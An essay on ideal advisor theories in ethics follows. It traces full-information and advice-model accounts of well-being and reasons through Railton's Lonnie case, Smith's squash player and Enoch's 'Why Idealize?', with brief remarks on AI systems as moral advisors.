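# Ideal advisor theories in ethics and AI systems as moral advisors

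## What an ideal advisor theory says

An ideal advisor theory is a philosophical account of what is good for a person. It holds that something is good for someone if a fully informed and rational version of her, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it. This personal good, also called well-being or welfare, is what makes a life go well for the person living it, as opposed to what makes it admirable or useful to other people. The theories grew out of an older and simpler idea that a person does well when she gets what she wants.

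In this literature, the actual self is the person as she is, with her present knowledge, desires and limits. The ideal self is the hypothetical version of her who has full information and makes no errors of reasoning, and idealization is the set of changes that would turn the actual self into the ideal self. A full-information theory defines a person's good by what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995), one of the main critical discussions, calls the ideal self an "Ideal Advisor" when her role is to say what the actual self should want or do. Norlin (1995), reviewing that article, put the theory's question as "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?"

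The idea of an ideal advisor has gained some practical interest because people now propose artificial moral advisors, AI systems that would help a person make moral decisions. Some of these proposals give the AI part of the role that philosophers gave to an imaginary version of that person.

### From desire to advice

The theory is easiest to understand if one builds it up from something simpler and sees where the simpler thing goes wrong. The starting point is the plain desire theory:

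1. Something is good for a person if and only if she desires it.

Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that getting what one wants means only that the desired thing comes about, whether or not one feels satisfied. Most defenders of the theory would add that fulfilling a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. Thomas Hobbes expressed a similar view in 1651. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how anyone could benefit a woman by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will.

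Now suppose that she wants to drink from a glass on the table because she thinks it holds water, but it actually holds bleach. This example, from a post on the web forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author, refutes the plain theory as it stands, because she wants to drink from the glass and doing so would only harm her.

A defender might reply that only intrinsic desires count, meaning desires for things for their own sake. Most desire theorists accept this restriction anyway. It handles the bleach case, because the woman wants the contents of the glass only as a means to quenching her thirst, and only because she is mistaken about what the glass contains. But it does not handle Heathwood's case of a man who craves a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, and his mistake is about what it will do to him.

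The best-known case in this literature comes from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He wants a tall glass of milk, both to settle his stomach and because he craves something familiar. He does not know that he is dehydrated, which is common in tourists and which they often cannot detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. His desire for milk rests partly on a false belief about what will settle his stomach, but it is also partly a homesick craving, which the restriction to intrinsic desires would not remove.

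The plain theory also misses things in the other direction. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. It would be odd to conclude that pineapple could do nothing for him. Cases of both kinds suggest the same revision:

2. Something is good for a person if and only if she would desire it if she were fully informed and rational.

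This is the informed desire theory, and most of its detail concerns what "fully" requires. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a growing list of conditions. A person must know about the thing she wants and what would follow from getting it. Many philosophers add that she must know about the alternatives too. She must also be able to understand these facts, since someone can have them and fail to take them in. Even that may not be enough. To form a sensible preference between two films, she would have to know what effect each would have on her, and perhaps she could learn that only by watching them. Finally, she must be instrumentally rational, meaning good at choosing means to her own ends.

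Railton's version idealizes the advisor about as far as any such theory does. He gives the actual person unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of the facts and laws of nature that bear on her body, mind, circumstances and history. This knowledge must also be vivid. A person who doubts whether something is really good for her often suspects that one or two striking features of it have captivated her, and learning more facts would not help much if she didn't grasp them vividly.

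If Lonnie had all this, he would no longer want the milk. He would see that he was dehydrated and that milk would make his condition worse, and he would want clear fluids instead.

Not everyone thinks the revision is necessary. Heathwood himself has argued that the plain theory can handle the cherry pie. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man who wants it, but very bad for him on balance, because the allergic reaction will frustrate many of his other desires, such as not feeling sick and going for a hike. The same reasoning would cover Lonnie, who wants his stomach to settle at least as much as he wants milk. This reply is respectable, and it doesn't require guessing what an all-knowing Lonnie would want. It seems to handle the pineapple less well. The person has no present desire for the fruit, so the plain theorist has to count a desire that will arise only once the person has started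 eating.

The informed desire theory has its own problem, which comes from the idealization. In an example from the LessWrong post, a woman wants to go to the cinema, and it would be good for her to look up when the film starts. Her fully informed self has no desire to look it up because she already knows. Lonnie's case can be extended to show the same problem. It would be good for Lonnie to ask a pharmacist what is wrong with him, but an all-knowing Lonnie would have no desire to ask.

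Missing knowledge is only one reason why an ideal self's wants may not suit the actual person. Heathwood takes another example from the philosopher James Griffin, who had no taste for caviar. A version of Griffin who fully appreciated everything there is to enjoy might well want some, but serving it to the actual Griffin wouldn't benefit him, since he lacks the palate to enjoy it.

Hence the last step, which turns the ideal self from a model into an advisor:

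3. Something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed and rational self, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it.

Philosophers call this the advice model, to distinguish it from the example model, which says a person should do whatever her ideal self would do. In "Facts and Values", published the same year as *Moral Realism*, Railton defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. *Moral Realism* gives a looser version, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

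The formula contains two wants. The outer want is the ideal self's. The inner want is the one he would like to have if he were back in the actual self's condition, with the actual self's ignorance and tastes. Lonnie-Plus, as Railton calls the ideal version of Lonnie, sees that Lonnie is dehydrated and that plenty of clear fluid would soon put him right and ease his homesickness too. He weighs how unpleasant Lonnie would find drinking it against what would happen if the dehydration continued. He might then come to want that, if he were in Lonnie's place, he would want clear fluids instead of milk. If Lonnie cannot be brought to want them, Lonnie-Plus might want him at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want.

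The same procedure gives sensible answers where the informed desire theory went wrong. Lonnie-Plus does not need a pharmacist, but he can want Lonnie to see one. Griffin's ideal self can enjoy caviar and still want his actual self to have a sandwich.

Lonnie-Plus's views about what he would want in Lonnie's place amount to a ranking, so Lonnie's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for him. Several options may tie for first place, and Railton accepts that there can be more than one best thing for Lonnie. Railton also expects the ranking to explain events. He adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state as Lonnie but happens to want clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless. Both acted on what they wanted, and Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Convincing Lonnie that milk was good for him would not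 help him.

Lonnie-Plus is so different from Lonnie that there may be no fact about what he would want. Railton discusses this worry in a long footnote, but admits that he can only begin to answer it. There do seem to be definite answers about what a person would want after a small change of belief. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long enough chain of such changes might lead to Lonnie-Plus, if the order in which Lonnie learned things had no lasting effect on what he wanted. Railton rightly calls that "a big 'if'", since a man who learned about wine before religion might end up with different tastes than if he had learned about them in the opposite order.

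### Who added what

The theory took about a century to reach this form. Sobel traces it to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, on which the better of two options for a person's well-being is the one she would prefer for itself if she were fully acquainted with both. The first extended treatment is probably Henry Sidgwick's, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick considered identifying a person's good with what he would desire if he could foresee perfectly what getting it would be like. He required this forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual", which is the origin of the theory's demand for vividness. As Heathwood points out, Sidgwick did not in the end accept this account of a person's good.

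John Rawls accepted a similar view, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he applied it to whole lives rather than single desires. He held that a person's good depends on the long-term plan she would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and having a sense of what carrying out each plan would be like. The best plan is the one that would best satisfy her more fundamental desires. On this view, a person can have reasons to give up many small satisfactions for a life she prefers as a whole, which the plain desire theory has difficulty explaining.

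Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced the imagined moment of perfect insight with cognitive psychotherapy, a process that a real person might at least begin. The person confronts her desires with the relevant information, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. Murphy (1999) notes that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. If Lonnie had fallen ill before anyone had established what dehydration does to the body, Brandt's therapy might have left his desire for milk untouched, whereas Lonnie-Plus would still have known the effects of dehydration.

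John Harsanyi came to the subject from economics, where it was already common to measure welfare by preferences. His 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior" defends what he called preference autonomy, the principle that in judging what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The preferences that count are those the person would have if he had the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi contributed the condition about state of mind, which is useful because a person who knows everything about his situation may still choose badly when he is tired, frightened or, like Lonnie, homesick.

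Railton added a second layer of wanting, desires about desires, which makes the ideal self an advisor. None of the other accounts that Murphy compares depends on such desires.

### Two intuitions that pull apart

Full-information theories still have defenders despite decades of counterexamples. Loeb (1995) thinks this is because the theories seem to satisfy "two very powerful intuitions, one motivational and the other epistemological". The motivational intuition is that a person's good must have some tie to what moves her. The epistemological intuition is that better information improves motivation, so what she would want if she understood the facts better is a better guide to her good than what she wants now.

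The motivational intuition is called internalism about personal good. In Railton's formulation, as Heathwood reports it, whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with something she would find attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. An objective theory of well-being has no such requirement. It might hold that knowledge benefits a person whether or not she could ever come to care about it.

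For Lonnie the two intuitions agree. Clear fluids would serve his existing desire to feel better, and he would also want them if he knew more. But Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions, and that we should therefore give up full-information theories. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the difficulty by comparing Brandt with Railton. Brandt makes a person's good depend on how the actual person would respond to more information, which leaves out any information she could not take in, even though it may bear on what is good for her. Railton includes all of that information, but the desires that determine her good then belong to a being with superhuman powers, and it is no longer obvious that they are hers in the sense the motivational intuition requires.

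Railton's answer rests on psychology. Suppose a man wants something, wonders whether it is really good for him, and then learns that with full information he would want himself not to want it. He may still want it, and Railton grants that neither reason nor logic may require him to change the desire. Railton claims only that someone genuinely and vividly convinced that he would, with full information, want himself not to have a desire would presumably feel that this counted against acting on it.

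That seems true of Lonnie. He may still crave milk, but he will hardly be indifferent to learning that everyone who understands his condition, including his fully informed self, would keep it from him. How far this applies beyond such cases is less clear. Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus both want a settled stomach and disagree only about how to get it. Where full information would give a person entirely new ends, there is no shared purpose to make the advice matter to them, and Railton's psychological claim has to hold without that support.

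### Good, reasons and rightness

So far the theory has been about personal good. Philosophers have also used the same approach to define moral rightness and a person's reasons for action, and failing to distinguish these uses causes much confusion.

Bernard Williams, Stephen Darwall, David Lewis and Michael Smith all defended accounts of practical reasons that Sobel regards as comparable to full-information accounts of well-being. Roughly, these accounts hold that a person has reason to do what she would want to do, or would want herself to do, under improved conditions. An account of reasons can count all her informed desires, but an account of her personal good has to exclude some, because people also want things for others. Suppose that Lonnie shares his room with a traveller who is sicker than he is, and that they have one bottle of water between them. Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to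 hand it over. That could well give Lonnie a reason to do so, but it would be strange to say that losing the water was good for him. It would be a sacrifice, and a theory of personal good needs to allow for sacrifices that people make knowingly. The theory therefore has to pick out, from everything that the ideal self would want, the part that concerns the person's own good. Sobel concedes that nobody has found an easy way to do this.

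As Zhuang (2025) observes in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton began with what is good for individuals in order to reach an account of moral rightness. He did not think that what is good for someone and what is morally right coincide. He borrows David Hume's Sensible Knave, who breaks his word, cheats and steals whenever it suits him. According to Railton, the Knave can admit that his attitude is unjust, fully understand what that means, and ask why it should matter to him. If his ends really are so different from other people's, he may have no reason to be just, but he is still unjust.

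Similarly, a person's good can conflict with decency. The definition of Lonnie-Plus doesn't guarantee that he has good taste or is kind. Rawls imagined a gifted man whose one aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and it is hard to prove that full information would change that aim. Railton accepts that his account may have awkward results here, since some people may by nature need unappetizing things to flourish. He would rather call a cruel want morally bad, or a vulgar one aesthetically worthless, than insist that such a want could never be part of anyone's good. An ideal advisor of Railton's kind therefore knows everything about how to make one person's life go well but has no built-in concern for anyone else's.

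For a figure who does judge impartially one has to go to a different tradition. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed to explain moral judgements by the reactions of an ideal observer. To call an act right, on his analysis, is to say roughly that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. Firth gave the observer six characteristics:

- omniscience about non-ethical facts;
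- "omnipercipience", the power to imagine all those facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if they were present;
- disinterestedness, the absence of any special interest in particular people or things;
- dispassionateness, the absence of emotions such as jealousy or love that fix on particular individuals;
- consistency, so that the observer reacts in the same way to the same act on every occasion;
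- normality in all other respects, so that the observer is still recognizably human.

The first two items closely resemble Railton's description of Lonnie-Plus, and his account also has a counterpart to the restriction to non-ethical facts. If the observer already knew which acts were right, or the advisor already knew what was good for Lonnie, defining rightness or goodness by what they approve would be circular.

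From the third item on, the two figures have little in common, and the LessWrong post warns against confusing them. Any ideal observer will do for any case, because an ideal observer is not a better version of any particular person, and the verdict is supposed to hold for everyone. Each person has their own ideal advisor, whose advice depends on what that person is like. In the case of the two sick travellers and the single bottle, an ideal observer would react in exactly the same way if the travellers changed places. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie, with Lonnie's attachments and history, so what he wants Lonnie to do with the bottle will depend on what sort of man Lonnie is.

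## Why the ideal self gives advice and not an example

Someone who only copied what a wiser version of herself would do would miss reasons that come from her own ignorance. A filmgoer who doesn't know when her film starts has a reason to look it up, but her fully informed self would already know and so wouldn't look.

Philosophers call the mistake behind such cases the conditional fallacy, a name familiar from Shope (1978). Suppose someone explains a claim p by saying that p is true if and only if b would happen if a did. The explanation goes wrong if a's happening would change whether p is true. For the filmgoer, p is "it would be good for her to look up the time", a is her becoming fully informed, and b is her wanting to look it up. Here p is true, but it would be false if a happened. Theories of reasons still face this problem. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional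 Fallacy*, raises it against a recent theory by Kate Manne.

The problem also arises for things people want for their own sake. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, thinks that gaining information is sometimes good for a person in itself, and that a fully informed self would never want any more of it. So setting aside the filmgoer, because looking up a time is only a means to seeing a film, does not remove the problem. Better reasoning causes the same difficulty. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses a man who keeps making logical mistakes and could take a logic course. He surely has a reason to take it, but his ideally rational self makes no mistakes and would get nothing out of it.

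In these cases the ideal self lacks a desire that the actual person ought to have. Michael Smith's angry squash player, a case he adapted from Gary Watson, is more alarming because the ideal self has a desire that would be dangerous to copy. A man suffers a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were calm and rational, he would want to walk over and shake hands. But if he gets within reach of his opponent while angry, he will hit him, so he should leave the court without a word and cool down.

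If the ideal self imagines being in exactly the player's position, he has to either include the player's fury or leave it out. R. M. Hare, whom Sušnik quotes, raised this problem about putting oneself in someone else's shoes in general: "Are the likes and dislikes part of the shoes or not?" The fury is the most important fact about the player's situation. If the ideal self takes it on, he is no longer ideal, but if he leaves it out, he is in a different situation and his example doesn't help the player.

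### What Williams asked of a reason

Smith's case concerns reasons for action, not personal good, and belongs to a debate that Bernard Williams began. Williams defended internalism about reasons, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from her "subjective motivational set" to doing it. The set includes her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of judging things. Sound deliberation corrects her false beliefs and mistakes in reasoning.

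A person can have a reason to do something before she wants to do it. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to spend the day at the beach, where the quickest way to get there is the Number 5 bus. She has a reason to take that bus even if she has never heard of it, because she would want to take it if she deliberated with the right facts. Correcting a false belief can also take a reason away. In Williams's example, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, since he would lose the desire if he knew.

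Williams's main argument was that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. If a person has a reason to act, he wrote, "it must be possible" for him to act for that reason. Owen's family honour, for example, supposedly gives him a reason to join the army. If nothing Owen cares about could lead him to join, however well he deliberated, the supposed reason could never explain his joining, so Williams denied that Owen had such a reason.

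Sobel doubts that this argument supports as much as Williams thought. If "possible" means possible in any way, almost anything meets the condition. Brain surgery could give a man an interest in counting blades of grass, but that hardly shows that he has a reason to count them now. If "possible" means possible through sound deliberation from what he already cares about, the condition is the same as internalism and cannot be an argument for it. I think Sobel is right about the logic, though the condition can still seem plausible in its own right, because it would be odd for someone to have a reason that could never play any part in anything he did.

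Williams's view leads easily to the example model, according to which a person has reason to do whatever her corrected self would be motivated to do in her circumstances. But this model implies the wrong conclusion about the squash player.

### Smith's repair

Smith's solution was to separate the person who judges from the situation he judges. Baker quotes Smith's explanation in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, which uses two possible worlds. The agent, with all his faults, is in the evaluated world. His fully rational self is in the evaluating world and forms a desire about what the faulty agent should do in the evaluated world. The fully rational squash player can see that his other self is about to lose control, so he wants him to leave the court. The fully rational logician can likewise want his muddled self to take the course. Railton had already made the same separation in his account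 of personal good.

The word "advisor" can mislead. Baker stresses that in Smith's theory nobody addresses anybody. The "advice" is just what the person, if she were ideal, would want her limited self to do.

This matters to Baker because he thinks a perfectly rational, all-knowing agent is impossible. Nobody can sensibly deliberate about whether to do something if she is already certain, on grounds other than her own deliberation, that she will do it, and an all-knowing agent would have that certainty about all her future actions. Baker argues that the ideal advisor can't avoid this problem by thinking only about someone else's choices and knowing nothing of her own, because her advisee isn't someone else. An advisor who knows everything about her advisee knows what the advisee would do if she became ideal, and so knows what she herself would do. Baker directs this argument at theories,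 like Smith's, that explain all practical reasons in terms of an ideal agent. He takes no position on whether it works against Railton's narrower theory.

An advisor also needs to know which of the advisee's traits to take as given. He should allow for the squash player's temper but not go along with the other man's desire to drink from the glass of petrol. Smith counts a preference for beer over wine as part of a person's circumstances, but Tubert notes that he provides no general way of telling which parts of someone's psychology to include. She proposes asking whether a desire depends on another through reasoning. The man wants to drink from this glass because he wants a gin and tonic and thinks the glass contains one, so the advisor can correct that desire. The desire for a gin and tonic doesn't depend on a further desire, so the advisor has to take it as given, along with what the man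 can and can't do. Taking a desire as given does not mean recommending that anyone act on it. The squash player's urge to hit his opponent may not depend on any further desire either, and the advisor should work around it.

### Johnson's reply

Robert Johnson objected that Smith had fixed the counterexamples by giving up the point of internalism, which was to connect reasons with motivation. The advice model, Johnson wrote in a passage that Tubert quotes, "connects reasons to advice". The ideal squash player wants his actual self to leave the court but has no desire to leave it himself, and the actual player may have no such desire either. So there can be a reason to leave the court even though neither of them is motivated to do so.

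Johnson's most vivid case is a man who wakes up believing that he is James Bond. His ideal self would advise him to seek medical help. But the ideal self has no delusion, so he has no reason to see a doctor himself, and the deluded man cannot recognize that anything is wrong with him. He might go to a hospital for some other reason, but his delusion can't be his reason for going. If he has a reason to seek treatment, no version of him could act on it, and Williams had denied that such reasons exist.

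Sobel reached much the same point independently (he notes that he read Johnson too late to take him into account) but drew the opposite conclusion. He calls a reason fragile if the actual person has it and her ideal self would lose it in becoming ideal. He thinks fragile reasons are common. Some may even be "superfragile", so that a person can never have the reason and be moved by it at the same time. One example is a peculiar taste that everyone is glad to have experienced once and nobody wants again. Only someone who has tasted it can appreciate why it was worth tasting, and by then she has no reason to taste it. Sobel accepts the advice model and gives up Williams's requirement that a reason be able to explain action. He still holds that a person's reasons depend on her desires, but he denies that she, or any improved version of her, must be able to act on every reason she has.

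Robertson Ishii replies in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* that neither kind of reason threatens internalism. Tubert is also unconvinced by the example of the peculiar taste, since someone who has never had it could try it on the advice of a person she trusts. That seems right, because people often try strange food this way. Trusted advice doesn't help with the man who thinks he is Bond, because he will presumably dismiss whatever his friends tell him about his condition.

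Johnson's objection seems to me stronger against Smith's account of reasons than against Railton's account of a person's good. Arguably, a reason has to be something a person could act on. It is much less plausible that treatment can be good for the deluded man only if he could seek it on the grounds that he is deluded. He presumably wants many things that his delusion will ruin, and treatment would serve those wants however he came to receive it.

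### Defending Williams without an advisor

Sušnik also objects that if the advice model only needs an advisor who is well informed and reasons well, it is unclear why the advisor has to be a version of oneself. A neutral observer in the same position could do the job. This would support using AI systems as advisors, but it is awkward for internalists, who wanted a person's reasons to come from her own motivations.

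Sušnik's solution is to return to Williams and drop the ideal self. Williams required only that there be a deliberative route from the person's actual motivations to the action, not that a perfect being would desire it, and he allowed that an obstacle might have to be removed before she could take that route. According to Sušnik, the squash player does have a reason to congratulate his opponent. His rage keeps him from acting on that reason but doesn't eliminate it, and he is still capable of deliberating even though he is failing to do so. Anyone who deliberates imperfectly has room to improve, and a man who is bad at theoretical reasoning may be good enough at practical reasoning to see that he needs the logic course.

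Sušnik argues that the man who thinks he is James Bond has a reason to see a psychiatrist if there is a route by which he could discover his mistake. There may be one, since he may still have many true beliefs from his past life and could come to notice that they don't fit with being Bond. If he cannot possibly discover his mistake, he has no reason to go.

The last part is hard to accept because it implies that the man's reason to seek treatment disappears once his illness becomes bad enough, which is when he needs treatment most. Sušnik's claim about the squash player is more plausible, but I doubt it removes the need for advice. Even if the player has a reason to shake hands, he still has to decide what to do in the next ten seconds, and "go and shake his hand" is the wrong answer. Williams seems to have recognized this. In a reply to John McDowell that Tubert quotes, he says that someone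 who knows his self-control is unreliable has good reason to avoid things that a temperate person could safely do. Part of the disagreement may just be about whether "a reason" means something that counts in favour of an action or what a person should do all things considered.

Tubert instead tries to keep both the advisor and the link with motivation. She disagrees with Philip Pettit and Smith, who later argued that the advice model leaves room for external reasons, meaning reasons that the ideal self's advice supports but that the actual person can't recognize or respond to. Tubert thinks they overlook why we needed an advisor in the first place. The advisor told the squash player to leave because he took account of what the player couldn't do. He should also adjust his advice when there are considerations the player couldn't grasp. We don't advise a friend who is late for work to fly there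 with wings she doesn't have. Williams likewise held that "I cannot" puts a stop to a piece of advice.

If Tubert is right, the advice model never gives a person a reason they could not act on, and Johnson's objection fails. But the model then has the same drawback as Sušnik's view, because if the deluded man really cannot respond to any evidence of his condition, he seems to have no reason to get help.

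### What the ideal self could get across

Shemmer makes a similar objection to Railton's account of personal good, but reaches a much more damaging conclusion. He imagines having a glass that he thinks contains gin but actually contains bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. It seems that not drinking it would be good for him, and Railton's formula is supposed to imply this because his ideal self would want him to want not to drink. But he wanted to drink a moment ago, and nothing has happened to change his mind. His ideal self would therefore have to want him to acquire the opposite desire out of nowhere, which would be a break in his psychology, unconnected with anything he believes or plans. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable to want this for anyone, except in emergencies where keeping the old desire would be worse than the break.

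An obvious reply is that he never has to acquire the new desire, because asking what his ideal self would want him to want is just a way of finding out what is good for him. Shemmer answers that a full-information theorist can't say this. On the full-information theory, what is good for him is whatever his ideal self concludes, so the ideal self's thinking has to make sense before anyone knows what is good for him. The ideal self therefore can't want him to have the desire on the grounds that it would be good for him.

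If the ideal self imagined the actual self with all the information and asked what to want for him then, this imagined self would have the same knowledge and experience that made the ideal self's good different from the actual self's. The advice model was supposed to keep those two goods separate.

A better idea is that the ideal self wants him to have the desire after learning that the ideal self wants him to have it. If he trusts his ideal self, he might then change his mind in a perfectly ordinary way. But he shouldn't adopt just any desire on being told to. Shemmer therefore adds that the change must be rational for him, which requires that the ideal self could justify it either to him or to someone he has good reason to trust. Advice that fails this test even in principle "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". The result is roughly this:

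- Something is good for a person if and only if her ideal self, supposing that she learns of the recommendation, could reasonably want her to want it, given that it would have to be rational for her to take the recommendation up.

This works well when the ideal self knows something that bears on what the person already wants. If the glass contains petrol, someone could show her the evidence, and she would rather not die. But suppose she has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and her ideal self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the ideal self can't justify recommending vanilla. Tasting vanilla caused the ideal self to prefer it, but this doesn't show that the actual person should, unless vanilla serves some aim she already has. Shemmer thinks this holds even if she would prefer vanilla after trying it, because on a desire theory the preference is what makes vanilla better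 for the ideal self, and the actual person doesn't have that preference. The ideal self also can't appeal to her general desire for pleasure, because desire theories are meant to explain what pleasure and well-being are, so this would be circular.

Even a link with her existing aims may not be enough. Perhaps she once felt a particular delight when eating ice cream and would love to feel it again, and her ideal self reports that mango produces the same delight. Nobody can check whether the two experiences feel alike. The ideal self's tastes may also change, since even someone who knows everything else hasn't yet experienced the next moment. If the advice changed with those tastes, there would be no settled fact about what was good for her. The advice would stay the same only if it were based on her own aims, or aims she should have, and on publicly available information about how to achieve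 them.

Shemmer admits that this leaves out a lot. He imagines going to the latest Bond film because he wants to see a good action film. It is one, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. Most of us would say that a drama would have been better for him. Yet the film was what he wanted, so no information available beforehand could have given him a reason to change his mind. In a more serious case, the ideal self of a bigot who despises gay people spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and loses his prejudice. To an outsider, it seems clear that losing his hatred would make the bigot's life better. But if the bigot heard about the change, he would conclude that his ideal self had gone mad. Shemmer thinks we must either reject the analysis or revise our intuitions about such cases.

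I would first question the step about ice cream. People have good evidence about what they will enjoy before they try it, such as the recommendation of a friend who has been right about ten other desserts. Shemmer can reply that this relies on the notion of enjoyment, which a desire theorist isn't entitled to use in defining a person's good. I accept that, but it is a problem about definitions and doesn't show that the friend can't justify her recommendation. The bigot's case is harder to answer in this way, because he has no record of good advice from people whose judgement he would accept on this subject.

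### Advice to a real listener

Unlike Smith's and Railton's ideal selves, a friend, a doctor or an AI system has to put advice into words, so the puzzle about definitions becomes a practical problem. Such an advisor needs to know the listener's present condition as well as the facts of the case. "Shake his hand" is good advice to a calm squash player, but an advisor who understood sportsmanship and didn't know about this player's temper would get someone hurt by giving it.

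An advisor can also allow for the listener's weaknesses in ways that no longer count as advice. Tubert discusses Eric Wiland's example of a therapist who tells a couple to abstain from sex because she expects this will get them to have more of it. Wiland uses it to show that what an advisor recommends can differ from what she wants. Tubert answers that the therapist is treating the couple through a kind of manipulation, not advising them. Advice takes account of a person's failures of rationality but still addresses the rational part of her. This distinction seems sensible, though it will often be hard to tell from outside whether someone is advising or manipulating.

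Shemmer's test does not require the listener to understand the justification. Lonnie needn't understand dehydration if he has good reason to trust a pharmacist who does. How far people should rely on moral advice whose justification they don't understand is a separate question. At a minimum, someone the listener could reasonably trust must be able to see why the advice is right. An advisor that reaches correct verdicts by a process nobody can check would not meet this requirement.

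A real advisor does have the advantage of time. Shemmer notes that an ideal self can always want the actual self to want to be better informed, and most people want that already. So an advisor who can't yet justify a verdict can often recommend something that would help the listener see it. The man who thinks he is James Bond might agree to check whether his memories fit. The bigot might agree to have dinner with someone. If he refuses that too, the advisor may still be right about what would improve his life, but on Shemmer's view it has no advice left to give him.

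## Whether the advisor's verdict makes something good or only reports it

An ideal advisor's verdict could be value-making, meaning that it makes something good, or value-tracking, meaning that it only reports what is good anyway. Naming a boat and recording its name differ in the same way. When a woman names her boat *Marigold*, that is the boat's name because she chose it. A harbour clerk who enters the name in a register only reports it, and he can get it wrong.

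On the standard ideal advisor theory, the advisor's verdict makes something good for a person. Clear fluids are good for the dehydrated Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to want them. Sobel treats this as the defining feature of a subjective account of well-being: the right sort of desire has to ground a person's good, not just coincide with it. Someone who believed in objective goods could agree that Lonnie-Plus always wants what is good for Lonnie, but would say that he wants it because he can see that it is good. On that view, his verdict reports what is good, just as a good watch shows noon because it is noon.

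An advisor can be wrong about what is good only if his verdict reports what is already good. If Lonnie-Plus's verdict is what makes something good for Lonnie, then Lonnie-Plus cannot misjudge Lonnie's good, and it is harder to explain why he has to be so well informed.

### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch pressed this point in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?". Arthur Ripstein, Elijah Millgram and others had made similar complaints, but Sobel considers Enoch's version the most fully developed. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that ideal advisor theories give the right answers about what is good for people. He asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should turn to desires that nobody actually has.

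He illustrates this with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on your watch, and a well-kept watch is more likely to match it. Suppose instead that the time did depend on your watch, so whatever it showed was correct. Then a watch with a weak battery would be as accurate as any other, and you would have no reason to charge it for the sake of accuracy.

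In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who gives authority to improved responses over actual ones needs a reason for doing so, beyond the fact that the improved responses yield the right answers.
2. The natural reason for improving a judge's conditions is that she will then be better at tracking a truth that doesn't depend on her.
3. If the ideal self's wanting is what makes something good, there is no independent truth about what is good for her to track.
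4. So defenders of a value-making theory cannot give the natural reason.
5. No other reason fits with the idea that desires make things good.
6. So they have no good reason to idealize.

Getting the right answers is usually a virtue in a theory, but a theory can do that without explaining anything, so the first premise is less demanding than it may look. For example, we could list everything we already believe to be good for Lonnie and define his ideal self as someone who would recommend whatever is on the list. Enoch suspects that idealizers have done something similar, and the history of the theory gives him some support. Philosophers moved from actual desires to informed ones because the theory gave the wrong answer about the milk and bleach, and from informed desires to advice because it gave the wrong answer about the cinema times.

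Enoch defends the fifth premise by going through the alternatives, the best of which comes from David Lewis. People who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it as fully as they can, and they trust their desires more when they succeed. An ideal advisor theory could be this ordinary habit taken to its limit. Enoch accepts the description but doesn't think it helps. He thinks most people believe, perhaps without noticing, that things are good or bad independently of their responses, so the best explanation of the habit is that they think vivid imagination helps them find out what is good. This would explain the habit even if the belief behind it were false.

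Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against idealizers who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer their theory as a revision that keeps the parts worth keeping. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all presented their accounts in roughly this spirit. They would still have to explain why the habit of seeking information is worth keeping once we stop believing that it leads us to independent truths about value, so a direct answer to Enoch's argument would be better.

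Enoch also argues that the reasons for basing a theory on desires favour actual desires over idealized ones. Railton wanted a person's good to suit her and engage her, and Williams wanted reasons to be capable of explaining what people do. Enoch thinks both ideas are about people as they are. If actual desires gave the right answers, he suggests, no one would have bothered with idealized ones. The desire theorist's dilemma is that she has a good reason to care about actual desires, even though following them would sometimes mean drinking bleach, but no reason to care about the idealized desires that give better answers.

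### Sobel's perfect forecast

Sobel replies that the ideal self tracks facts about what an option would be like, such as living in a particular city or being married to a particular man, rather than facts about its value. People often get these facts wrong, and the ideal self has full and vivid information so that she can get them right. Once she has an accurate picture of an option, whether she wants it settles whether it is good for her. Sobel calls the accurate picture she needs a "perfect forecast", a phrase he takes from Sidgwick.

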